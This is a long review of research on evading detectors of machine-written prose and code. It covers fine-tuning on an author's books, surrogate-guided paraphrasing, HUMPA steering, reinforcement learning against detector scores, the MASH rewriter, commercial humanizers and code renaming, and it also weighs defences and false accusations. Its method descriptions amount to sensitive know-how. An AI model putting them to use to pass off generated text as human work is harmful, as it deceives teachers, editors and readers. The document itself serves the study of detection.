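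Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the excerpts and the authors' own passages, and replaced the few excerpts that repeated text verbatim, so copying doesn't explain the result. Evading detection didn't make the writing worse either. Readers from leading American creative-writing programmes strongly preferred human imitations to those by prompted AI. But once the AI was fine-tuned, a statistical model of their choices gave a 74% chance that they would pick its excerpt as closer to the author's style, and a 58% chance that they would pick it as better written.

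Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, so cost is not a great obstacle. A lack of text is a bigger one, because every author in the experiment had published books, and few students have written that much.

The gap between the two methods may arise because a chatbot's recognisable habits come largely from its final training, in which it learns to follow instructions and answer questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes research that found the largest differences from human writing in models with this training. Language models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives up to twice as often. Pangram describes detection as a form of author identification, in which each model counts as a single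 author whose choices are limited by the need to be clear and helpful. In those terms, fine-tuning a model produces a new author that the detector has not learned to recognise, which prompting does not do.

This is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, for prompted text, the density of clichés in an excerpt accounted for 16% of the statistical link between a high Pangram score and expert readers' dislike of the excerpt. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none. That suggests fine-tuning removed a real feature of machine writing, but the analysis concerns what readers liked and doesn't show what Pangram's scores were based on.

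### Whether fine-tuned text is still distinguishable

Some fine-tuned text evades detectors while remaining quite unlike human writing, and some seems to have come genuinely closer to it.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, trained three small models on the works of seven classic authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model then continued real passages from their opening words. Fast-DetectGPT, the predictability-based detector, had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text, but on the three models' imitations its AUROC was 0.33, 0.18 and 0.09. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the real author's writing as more machine-like than the imitation.

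The reversal happened because the detector relies on machine text being more predictable and less varied than human text. Gao and colleagues estimated variety from the number of dimensions that a text's words occupy when a neural network represents them as points in space. In ordinary text, the average was 10.0 for humans and 6.6 for machines. In the literary sample, it was 12.0 for Austen and 13.1 for the machine. The reversal likely also happened because Austen and Dickens appear many times in language models' training data, which makes the originals unusually predictable, like the Declaration of Independence.

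A detector with an AUROC of 0.09 misleads its users, but the two kinds of text were still easy to tell apart, since reversing every verdict would raise the AUROC to 0.91. A trained classifier confirmed this. Its AUROC on the literary imitations was 0.53 after training on general machine text and above 0.999 after training on other imitations from the same collection. The imitations had crossed the detectors' decision boundaries but were still far from human writing in total variation distance.

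Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets by many people, so the model imitated tweets in general rather than one person's style. On an equal mix of human and machine tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% for the ordinary model to 49.4% for the fine-tuned one, about the same as guessing. They also trained a classifier on each model's own output, which is the best case for a detector, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 71.6%. Human judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

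Here the classifier had exactly the right examples and still misclassified more than a quarter of the tweets, so fine-tuning probably did bring the text closer to human writing. How close is uncertain, because another classifier might find differences that this one missed, and a single tweet offers little evidence. An accuracy of 71.6% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43, so an account with many such tweets could still be detectable.

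### Why scientific writing is hardest to catch

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* notes that AI detectors are probably used most on scientific writing. All three detectors also did worst on Epoch AI's imitations in that genre. The difference between genres is well measured, at least for these detectors and models, but the explanations for it are mostly conjecture.

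Machine-written science isn't hard to detect in general. The three detectors made only one mistake in total on the 99 scientific passages from basic prompts. Ren and colleagues found that the same version of Pangram caught 96% of scientific abstracts that models had rewritten with an ordinary prompt. Their own detectors could learn to recognise even disguised abstracts, so imitated scientific prose probably still differs from human scientific prose in ways that the commercial detectors haven't learned to use.

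Thresholds may account for some of the gap. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of human fiction and missed 5% of imitated fiction, while in science it wrongly flagged 1% and missed 29%. One would expect this if Originality.ai tended to score fiction as more machine-like than science, whoever wrote it, and applied the same threshold to both. A separate threshold for each genre would then narrow the gap, but more scientists would be wrongly accused of using AI. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages in any genre, so one can't tell from their results whether they also score fiction as more machine-like. Pangram was trained on human texts that it had wrongly flagged, which could have made it less likely to flag scientific writing if many of those texts were formal prose, but nobody outside the company can check.

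The style of the genre may also matter. Scientific prose is dense and full of abstract nouns, and so is the default style of language models, according to research described by Carnegie Mellon University. A model therefore has to change its default style less to imitate a scientist than to imitate a novelist. On this account, plain scientific passages would already lie fairly close to the detectors' thresholds, and five samples would be enough to push some of them across. Testing this idea would require the detectors' underlying scores, but Epoch AI reported only their verdicts. Copying could add to the effect, because scientists reuse stock phrases that a model could easily pick up from the samples.

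In a short story, by contrast, the model chooses the plot, images and dialogue, and each choice can reveal its habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues list clichés, purple prose and too much exposition among the signs of machine-written fiction. Including writing samples in the prompt seems to do little to remove these signs. Pangram caught 97% of that team's prompted excerpts in 2025 and 99% of Epoch AI's imitated fiction in 2026, although the second test used much newer models.

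Formality alone doesn't predict which imitations will pass. In tests by Wang and colleagues, emails passed most often for every model they reported, but GPTZero judged Gemini 2.0 Flash's news articles to be human only slightly more often than its blog posts. Fiction is easy to catch when the evader relies on prompting, but Pangram almost always missed literary excerpts from fine-tuned models.

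## Rewriting and training against a detector's scores

An evader can also rewrite a model's finished output, or use a detector's scores to train a model whose text gets past it. These methods differ mainly in the detector access they require. Some need none, others need a surrogate (a detector the evader can query freely in place of the target detector), and the most demanding need outputs from the target itself. More access usually gives better evasion, though published success rates also depend on how each study defines success.

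### Rewriting without a detector

Paraphrasing is the oldest of these methods. *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) introduced DIPPER, a model that rewords machine-written text and can also reorder it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but replaces many of the word choices that detectors measure, which was enough to evade many early detectors.

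But a paraphraser is also a language model, and it adds patterns of its own. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3 model to paraphrase 2,000 machine-written texts. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.67 to 0.87, and that of RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, rose from 0.77 to 0.88. The originals came from older models and had an average perplexity of 14.9, almost the same as the human texts' 15.0, while the paraphrases averaged 9.3. The newer model had made the text more predictable, and so easier to detect for detectors that rely on predictability.

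*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark published in March 2026, points to the same conclusion. The researchers took 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections of questions, had a small general-purpose model rewrite them, first lightly and then heavily, and scored the results with five trained classifiers. Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. (The paper says it never lowered the AUROC, but DistilBERT's fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on one collection.) Heavy rewriting did help the evader, but no classifier's AUROC fell below 0.857 on that same collection. On the other collection, four of the five stayed above 0.87, and the fifth had been close to guessing before any rewriting.

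Studies disagree on how much repeated paraphrasing helps text evade detection. *PADBen* (2025) reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on direct model output fail badly on text paraphrased several times. Cheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect. MAGE was the strongest detector they tested, apart from two that look for watermarks. Three rounds of paraphrasing lowered its detection rate from 77% to 59% at a 1% false-positive rate but hardly changed its AUROC. RADAR's AUROC was higher after three rounds than before any paraphrasing.

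The choice of rewriter may matter more than the number of rounds. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human to AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram usually mistake the output of base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) for human writing, but not the output of the instruction-trained versions of the same models. This is more direct evidence that a chatbot's recognisable habits come from its final training. It also suggests an attack that needs no detector. Xu and colleagues trained a base model just enough to paraphrase, then used it to rewrite text repeatedly.

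### Guidance from a surrogate detector

Cheng and colleagues' own attack uses a detector during paraphrasing. A language model writes the paraphrase one token at a time, proposing several likely continuations at each position. The surrogate scores the text so far with each continuation added, and the program keeps the one with the most human-looking score. The text stays fluent because the program chooses only among likely continuations, and hundreds of these small choices together make the score look more human. Even a short text requires a very large number of detector calls, which is a good reason to use a surrogate instead of a commercial service.

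The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives, with AUROC in brackets. The surrogate was a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2.

| Detector | Unaltered text | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 16.3% (0.79) | 9.6% (0.79) | 0.0% (0.15) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% (0.67) | 32.6% (0.87) | 0.3% (0.34) |
| RADAR | 12.4% (0.77) | 14.0% (0.88) | 4.4% (0.77) |
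| MAGE | 76.8% (0.98) | 61.6% (0.97) | 14.2% (0.77) |

Guidance cut the detection rate by an average of 87.9% across eight detectors, two of which look for watermarks. The cut was 99.0% for Fast-DetectGPT and 64.5% for RADAR. These are relative reductions, and some of the detectors caught few machine texts even before the attack. RADAR, for example, caught only one in eight. The result for MAGE is more impressive, because its detection rate before the attack was high enough that somebody might rely on it.

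Guided paraphrasing starts afresh with every text. An evader can instead build the guidance into a model by training it on a detector's scores, but this is expensive for the largest models. HUMPA, a method from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing the Machine*, avoids the expense by training a small model and using it to steer a large one. The small model writes two responses to each prompt, a detector picks the more human-looking one, and training makes responses of that kind more likely. When the large model writes, HUMPA adjusts its probability for each possible next token $w$:

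$$\pi'(w) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(w)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fraction measures how much training raised or lowered the small model's probability for that token, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly this changes the large model's probability. Suppose the large model gives "moreover" a probability of 0.5, "also" 0.3 and "and" 0.2. If training halved the small model's probability for "moreover", left "also" alone and doubled "and", then with $\alpha = 1$ the products are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum gives 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, so "and" is now the most likely token. The evader needs the large model's probabilities for this, so in practice they need a model they can run themselves. The experiments used three open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

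HUMPA reduced AUROC by 70.4% on average and by 95.0% on the worst-affected dataset. It still worked when the small model had trained on a different academic discipline, or on English when the large model was writing German. Wang, Chen and colleagues also prove that with a suitable $\alpha$ the large model's text can reach the same average detector score as human text. Matching the average is a much weaker condition than matching the whole distribution, however. Text whose scores matched the human distribution would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC can't start above 1, so a fall of 70.4% leaves it at 0.30 or less, which means the detector usually rated HUMPA's text as more human than text people had written.

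Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used reinforcement learning to train a model directly on the scores of a surrogate, a smaller copy of a detector that had done well in a detection competition the previous year. Their system, SHADE, has a 3-billion-parameter model write a text, takes the surrogate's score as a reward, and makes well-rewarded kinds of text more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without it, full training produced text that repeated the same tokens over and over.

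The best version got 65 of 66 texts past the surrogate, compared with one of 66 for the original model. But it could write up to ten drafts and keep the first one that the surrogate passed comfortably. With a single draft, it got 39 of 66 (59%) past. Much of the near-perfect result therefore came from repeated tries, which are possible only for an evader who can check drafts against a detector.

### Querying the target

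In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) trained a rewriter against the detector they wanted to evade. They used the detector's scores or verdicts and didn't need to know how it worked.

Training a model to turn machine text into human text requires pairs of the two, which are scarce. Gu and colleagues created pairs by having language models rewrite human texts. They then trained a rewriter with only 0.1 billion parameters to recover the human original from the machine version. In a second stage, when the target detector still flagged a rewrite, training made the model less likely to produce that rewrite and more likely to produce the human original. In an optional last step, GPT-5 polished the result sentence by sentence, and the program kept each change only if the detector still classed the text as human.

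On average, 92% of the rewritten texts passed as human across five detectors and six kinds of text. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, the rate ranged from 73% for news to 100% for scientific papers. For texts rewritten with DIPPER, the 2023 paraphraser, the rate against the same classifiers was between 0% and 57%. The queries for the experiments on commercial detectors cost less than $20.

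The definition of success overstates the method's effect, because it includes texts that the detector would have missed anyway. Scribbr, one of the two commercial detectors, missed 56% of unaltered machine text on average, so rewriting accounts for only part of its 89% miss rate afterwards. Writer, the other, is a better test because it missed only about 23% before rewriting, compared with 88% after.

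Gu and colleagues also tested a defence. They retrained the classifiers on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 of the rewriter's outputs.

| Kind of text | Rewrites that passed, before and after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 95% → 1% | 99.7% → 30.6% |
| News | 73% → 0% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Short fiction | 90% → 1% | 99.1% → 87.3% |
| Humanities | 87% → 12% | 99.4% → 95.4% |
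| Social science | 98% → 0% | 99.0% → 83.8% |
| Science and technology | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 87.8% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the attack in five of the six domains, so the rewritten texts must have differed from human text in some way the classifiers could learn. It also lowered accuracy on undisguised text by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Most of that loss came from the essays, and the average without them is 8.6 points.

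The retraining set is a likely cause, because it contained human text and disguised machine text but no ordinary machine text. Retraining therefore did nothing to preserve the classifier's ability to recognize ordinary machine text. In the earlier example with two features, this is like replacing the threshold on predictability with one on slang, which misses most ordinary machine texts. If so, adding ordinary machine text to the set should recover some of the loss. The published figures can't confirm this, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new errors were missed machine texts or human texts wrongly flagged. The rewriter also had no chance to adapt to the retrained classifiers.

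### Why an attack on one detector works on others

A surrogate is only useful if text that fools it also fools the target. Cheng and colleagues tried four surrogates, and each reduced the detection rate by 81% to 88% on average across the eight detectors. They suggest that good detectors converge on the same characterization of human writing, so text that one classifies as human will tend to pass the others.

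Their AUROC figures fit this explanation poorly. If the surrogate's guidance had made the paraphrases resemble human writing, every AUROC would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Fast-DetectGPT's fell to 0.34 and the surrogate's to 0.15. Reversing the surrogate's scores would give an AUROC of 0.85. By Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, this requires a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between the paraphrases and human text, so the paraphrases still differed measurably from human writing.

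A more modest explanation is that detectors share cues, most obviously predictability. Guided paraphrases were less predictable than plain ones, with an average perplexity between 14.3 and 17.1, depending on the surrogate, compared with 9.3. A surrogate that has learned to associate predictable wording with machines will steer the paraphraser away from it, making the text harder to detect for every other detector that uses the same cue.

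On this account, how much of an attack carries over depends on how closely two detectors agree. Take all the drafts that an evader might produce of one text, and measure each detector's score for a draft in standard deviations from that detector's average. If the surrogate's score $S$ and the target's score $T$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, then

$$E[T \mid S = s] = \rho s$$

If an evader writes ten drafts and keeps the one that the surrogate rates most human, that draft will score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the surrogate's mean. The target's score falls by about 1.1 standard deviations if its correlation with the surrogate's is 0.7, but by only 0.3 if the correlation is 0.2. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found correlations of 0.72 and 0.74 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores on two sets of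 academic abstracts. Those correlations are across different abstracts, some of them human-written, and the agreement could well be lower across drafts of a single text.

Evasion can also transfer in only one direction. Gu and colleagues found that rewriters trained against classifiers also evaded the ratio-based detector Binoculars, but rewriters trained against Binoculars did not evade the classifiers. This makes sense if the classifiers use predictability as one of many features. A rewriter trained against them then has to change predictability as well as the other features, while one trained against Binoculars needs to change little besides predictability.

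SHADE's results show that success against a single surrogate detector can be a poor guide to success against others. Two versions of SHADE took part in a competition that tested texts on detectors the entrants had never seen. The version that had evaded the surrogate with 65 of 66 texts came sixth, and the version that had evaded it with 53 came seventh with almost the same score. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model may have learned to exploit the surrogate's peculiarities. They suggest training against several different detectors at once, which would presumably reduce this weakness.

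### What evasion costs in quality and meaning

SHADE evaded its surrogate mainly by writing more simply. The average text shrank from 551 words to 374 and became easier to read by a standard formula. The share of distinct words fell from 48% to 41% and the rate of repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%, although shorter texts normally repeat themselves less. These changes don't make the writing more human in any ordinary sense. A version with a stronger penalty repeated itself even more but evaded less often, so repetition didn't cause the evasion.

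The guided paraphrases seem to have been damaged less. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade paraphrases from 1 to 5 against the originals. Plain paraphrases averaged 4.75 and guided ones about 4.5, and 87% of the guided ones scored 4 or 5. MASH's rewriter damaged its text more, but the polishing step repaired most of the damage, raising the rewrites from 0.47 to 0.67 on an automatic measure of linguistic quality, about the level of the unaltered machine text. All these scores came from a model or a program, not from readers, and a text can score well overall despite a wrong date or a changed name.

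Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, looked for such errors by comparing 33 machine-written texts with the versions that 11 commercial humanizers had made of them for a public leaderboard in October 2026. A program checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted passages had survived. Depending on the humanizer, 35% to 65% of the documents that contained such details had at least one changed or dropped. Many of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks that nobody had said, such as sample sentences in an advice article, where rewording does little harm. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

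The checker reports some changes that didn't happen and misses some that did. A second AI system audited a sample and agreed with 26 of 31 reported changes, but no human checked the labels. In one text, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before, and the checker missed the change because the number 2 also appeared elsewhere.

Humanizers that evade detectors better may also distort the text more, but the evidence is inconclusive. Across the 11 humanizers, the rank correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. A comparison of so few tools could easily miss a real trade-off. Any trade-off isn't strict, though, because the most successful humanizer altered a number or name in 11 of 19 documents, while the second most successful did so in only four and one of the least successful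 did so in six.

HUMPA makes the trade-off adjustable through $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ moves the text further from both what the detector classifies as machine writing and the large model's normal output. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that quality losses stayed within a modest limit, as measured by overlap in words and meaning with other text.

### Commercial humanizers and conflicting results

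An evader who pays for a humanizer needs no detector or technical skill. The evidence conflicts on whether these tools work. Masrour and colleagues found that many detectors fail on humanized text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found Pangram largely robust to StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Karr and colleagues found that a different humanizer defeated Pangram almost completely.

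Karr and colleagues took 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each, two by rewriting the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts written from the articles, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After humanization, each detector missed at least 96% of all the machine-made versions. The humanized texts had a less varied vocabulary, with fewer long words and fewer words from a standard academic list. Neither detector had flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so a flag was still good evidence of machine writing, but a pass was almost no evidence that a person had written the text.

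Both results may be right, since they concern different humanizers, texts and versions of the detector. Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2 of Pangram, which predates the improvements of May 2026. Humanizers change too. The leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen used includes both tools and averages the results of seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, StealthGPT's texts were rated 60% likely to be human on average. Texts from the tool that had thoroughly beaten Pangram were rated 13%, the lowest on the leaderboard. An average over seven detectors doesn't show how any one of them did, but a humanizer's success in one test is clearly a poor predictor of its success in another.

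The gap between the attack papers and the March 2026 benchmark has other causes, including the benchmark's weaker rewriter. That rewriter had 1.5 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as MASH's, but it had only general instructions to sound more human. MASH's was trained on thousands of human examples and on the target detector's verdicts.

The benchmark's rewriter had no access to a detector, but paraphrases are harder to detect when the target detector itself guides the rewriting. When Cheng and colleagues used other detectors to guide the paraphrasing, MAGE caught between 14% and 29% of the paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate. When they used MAGE itself, it caught 4.5%, and its AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.77 or more when other detectors were used.

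The choice of measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Cheng and colleagues' attack left RADAR's AUROC at 0.77 but cut its detection rate at 1% false positives by nearly two thirds. The benchmark reports mostly AUROC, which fell from 0.990 to 0.857 under heavy rewriting for its most vulnerable classifier, DistilBERT. If a detector's scores were normally distributed, with the same spread for human and machine text, those two values would correspond to detection rates of 83% and 21% at 1% false positives. That would be a relative loss of 75%, not far short of the losses in the attack papers.

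Most of the benchmark's detection rates stay near 90% after heavy rewriting, but they use a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which makes these classifiers flag human writing far too often. On the collection with the 0.857 floor, the average score of the human-written answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.41, depending on the classifier. Almost all the scores seem to lie close to either 0 or 1, so the classifiers must have wrongly flagged roughly 8% to 41% of the human answers, too many for any university to use such a detector. The benchmark is good evidence that a small, untrained rewriter leaves plenty of traces, but it only weakly supports using those traces to detect AI text, because many innocent people could be accused.

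The same rewriting can also make text easier for some detectors to catch and harder for others. Wang, Zhu and Chen ran an openly available humanizer with 12 billion parameters on machine-written versions of American government texts. Humanizing raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.54 to 0.65 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69, but lowered RADAR's from 0.72 to 0.65. The most accurate detector was Jev, a general-purpose model that was given a single question about who had produced the text. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86, and at its natural cut-off it wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

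A detector that humanizers can defeat may still catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones when Gemini had only reworded the author's own text. An author who openly had a model improve an abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had it write the whole abstract and then used a humanizer on it. The instructions let Gemini rewrite freely, so correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

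## Making generated code look hand-written

Some tricks that disguise generated prose don't work on code, because the altered program still has to run. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) adapted a text detector to code. The text detector's training had included examples with letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets, but they left these out for code because the swaps would have made the programs invalid.

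In another respect, code is easier to disguise than prose. Someone who alters a program can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results automatically, whereas a humanizer that changes a number or a name in prose may leave an error that only a careful reader notices.

### What can change while the behaviour stays the same

The two invented Python functions below average a list of numbers and return 0 if the list is empty.

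```python
def calculate_average(numbers):
    """Calculate the average of a list of numbers."""
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        total += number
    return total / len(numbers)
```

```python
def avg(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    if n > 0:
        t = 0
        i = 0
        while i < n:
            t = t + xs[i]
            i = i + 1
        return t / n
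    return 0  # empty
```

The two versions give the same result for every list. The second has shorter names, a one-word comment instead of a description, and a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop, and it handles the empty case at the end. Renaming doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree, so it can mislead only a detector that uses the words. The new loop and the reversed condition change the tree as well. Neither version proves whether a person or a model wrote it, since many programmers write like the first and a model can write like the second.

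Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a detector. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples involving CodeGPTSensor, a detector for Java and Python. The detector classed a Java function by ChatGPT as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. After the researchers renamed one loop variable from `j` to `n`, it classed the function as human-written with 99.95% confidence. In the other example, replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop had almost the same effect.

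Layout is even easier to change. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that rewrites a file's indentation, spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. Indentation and blank lines were among the most informative features in the tests by Nirob and colleagues, and a formatter would remove most of that evidence from both human and machine code, though it would leave names and comments unchanged. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, made similar changes to all their data, converting tabs to spaces and shortening runs of blank lines. Their detector still came sixth of 81 in a competition, although they didn't measure how much the lost layout would have helped.

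A short program gives a detector little to work with, because a simple task such as averaging a list has only a few sensible solutions. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, limited their detector to 64 tokens per program instead of 512, and its macro-F1 on familiar kinds of code fell from 0.993 to 0.946. *Droid* reports that its smaller detector fell from 0.992 to 0.919 when the limit was reduced from 512 tokens to 128. Both tests truncated longer programs. Complete short programs may be even harder to classify, but *Droid* excluded those with fewer than six lines.

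Much real code is also written partly by a person and partly by a model. A programmer may start a file and let a model continue it, or have a model rewrite a finished program. *Droid* imitated this by keeping between 10% and 85% of the lines of human programs and having models supply the rest. Its detectors did worse on programs that kept more human lines, with an average correlation of −0.43. Neither "human" nor "machine" is a correct label for such a program, so anyone who wants to enforce a ban on AI has to decide how much machine-written code is too much.

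### Models that imitate programmers

*Droid* also provides a large test of deliberate disguise. It contains over a million programs in seven languages, written by people and by 43 models. They include contest solutions, general software and research code. About 160,000 of them (15%) are machine-generated code disguised as human-written.

Roughly half of the disguised programs came from prompts that told a model, in various ways, to write like a human. The rest came from models that the researchers had trained further on 157,000 pairs of programs, each pair containing a human and a machine response to the same request. Training taught the models to prefer the human response. The method, direct preference optimisation, gives the model a penalty for each pair:

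$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi_0(h)} - \log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(h)$ and $\pi(m)$ are the model's probabilities for the human and the machine program, $\pi_0$ is the corresponding probability before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities have to move before the penalty becomes small. At the start both fractions are 1, so the penalty is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the probability of the human program and halving that of the machine program lowers the penalty to 0.22. Training uses no detector, so the models learn to write like programmers in general rather than to exploit one detector's weaknesses.

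The researchers discarded programs that a parser couldn't read, but the filters they describe don't check whether a program works correctly. Some of the programs that evaded detection may therefore be too faulty for a student to hand in.

They tested five existing detectors on the disguised code: the text detectors GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT; M4, a classifier trained on machine-written text; and the code detectors GPTSniffer and CoDet-M4. They also retrained the last three on their own collection and built two new detectors, DroidDetect-Base and DroidDetect-Large. Recall is the share of a class that a detector labels correctly, so recall on disguised code is the detection rate, and recall on human code is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The last column of the table is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which would be 0 for a detector that guessed.

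| Detector | Recall on disguised code | Recall on human code | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| GPTSniffer | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| M4 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| CoDet-M4 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| M4, retrained | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| GPTSniffer, retrained | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| CoDet-M4, retrained | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
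| DroidDetect-Base | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DroidDetect-Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Neither recall figure is enough on its own to judge a detector. M4 detected more disguised code than any other existing detector, but only because it flagged most code of any kind, including 60% of the human programs. CoDet-M4 flagged human and disguised code almost equally often, so its results were practically useless for telling the two apart. GPTZero flagged human code nearly five times as often as disguised code.

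Even a recall of 0.93 on human code is low for a detector that people might use to make accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are disguised machine code and people wrote the rest. DroidDetect-Base would flag 92 of the disguised programs and 63 of the human ones, so 41% of its flags would be wrong. For DroidDetect-Large the figure would be 16%.

Retraining greatly improved the three older detectors on the collection as a whole. In classifying code as "human" or "machine", GPTSniffer's average F1 across languages rose from 0.52 to 0.97 and CoDet-M4's from 0.48 to 0.99. But the retrained detectors still caught only 51% to 67% of the disguised code. M4's detection rate fell from 73% to 67%, though this was still an improvement overall because its false-positive rate fell from 60% to 9%.

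*Droid* does not establish whether the older detectors did worse than DroidDetect because their retraining data lacked disguised code. It implies this by contrasting them with its own detector, "trained with explicit exposure to such samples", but says only that they were fine-tuned on the collection, which includes disguised code. If that code was in their training data, DroidDetect's advantage must come from its newer base model or its training method.

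The paper also doesn't say which label the disguised code received, though it explains how it reduced three labels (human, machine and machine-refined) to two for the older detectors. DroidDetect-Base has an F1 of 0.99 with two labels, which is hard to reconcile with errors on 7% of human code. The recall figures may therefore come from a version with more labels, in which labelling human code "machine-refined" counts as a mistake.

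The paper's abstract says that training on "a small amount of adversarial data" easily solves the problem. The result is encouraging, but 15% of a million programs isn't a small amount, and the published ablations don't test other amounts. The disguised programs in the test also presumably came from the same models and prompts as those in the training data, so someone using a new disguise might evade detection more often.

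Some of DroidDetect's mistakes suggest that it relies on superficial features. It classified one machine-written C++ file as human-written, apparently because of a licence notice at the top, even though another comment described the code as generated. It also flagged a human-written exercise that still contained the line "# Your code here", which resembles a phrase chatbots often use.

### Retraining on altered programs

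Yin and colleagues tested retraining more directly. They used 222,335 pairs of Java functions and 288,508 pairs of Python functions, each pairing one written by a human with one written by ChatGPT. They wrote a program to search for small changes to a function that make CodeGPTSensor misclassify it.

The program hides each name in turn to measure how much the detector's confidence depends on it, then replaces influential names with ones a code model predicts from context. It can also swap equivalent structures, such as `x += y` and `x = x + y`. In a machine-written function, it uses each form about as often as human programmers in the training data do. From many variants, it keeps those that best balance misleading the detector, preserving the names' meaning and changing few characters. It then combines and alters those variants again.

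Against the original detector, the search succeeded for 54% of the Java functions and 60% of the Python functions that the detector had classified correctly. It needed an average of 59 queries for Java and 49 for Python. In the successful versions, the search had renamed only 9% of the variables and other named items in Java and 6% in Python, though many also had structural changes.

To build an improved detector, CodeGPTSensor+, the researchers altered a random tenth of the training functions in this way. They mixed the results with unaltered functions at a ratio of 30 to 70 and trained the detector on this mixture for one more pass.

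| Test functions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Java | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Unaltered Python | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Altered Java | 0.325 | 0.944 |
| Altered Python | 0.260 | 0.969 |

The improvement did not reduce performance on unaltered code. Gu and colleagues' text classifiers, by contrast, lost accuracy on ordinary text after retraining without any ordinary machine text. Ordinary material made up 70% of Yin and colleagues' training data, which probably explains at least part of the difference, though the two studies also differ in many other ways.

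The original detector failed differently in the two languages, which the accuracy figures alone don't show. The search had altered machine-written functions to look human and human-written ones to look machine-written. In Java, the detector caught only 6.5% of the altered machine functions, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it still labeled about 96% of the altered human ones as human. In Python, it caught 69% of the altered machine functions but labeled almost none of the altered human ones as human. A few changes can therefore make an honest programmer's work look like a model's, although someone would normally have to search for them on purpose.

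Retraining also gave some protection against other ways of altering code. The researchers tried three published methods and found that a detector usually did best against the method it had trained on, but training on their own program's output transferred fairly well. CodeGPTSensor, retrained this way, correctly classified 96% of Python functions altered by one of the other methods, all of which had fooled the original detector.

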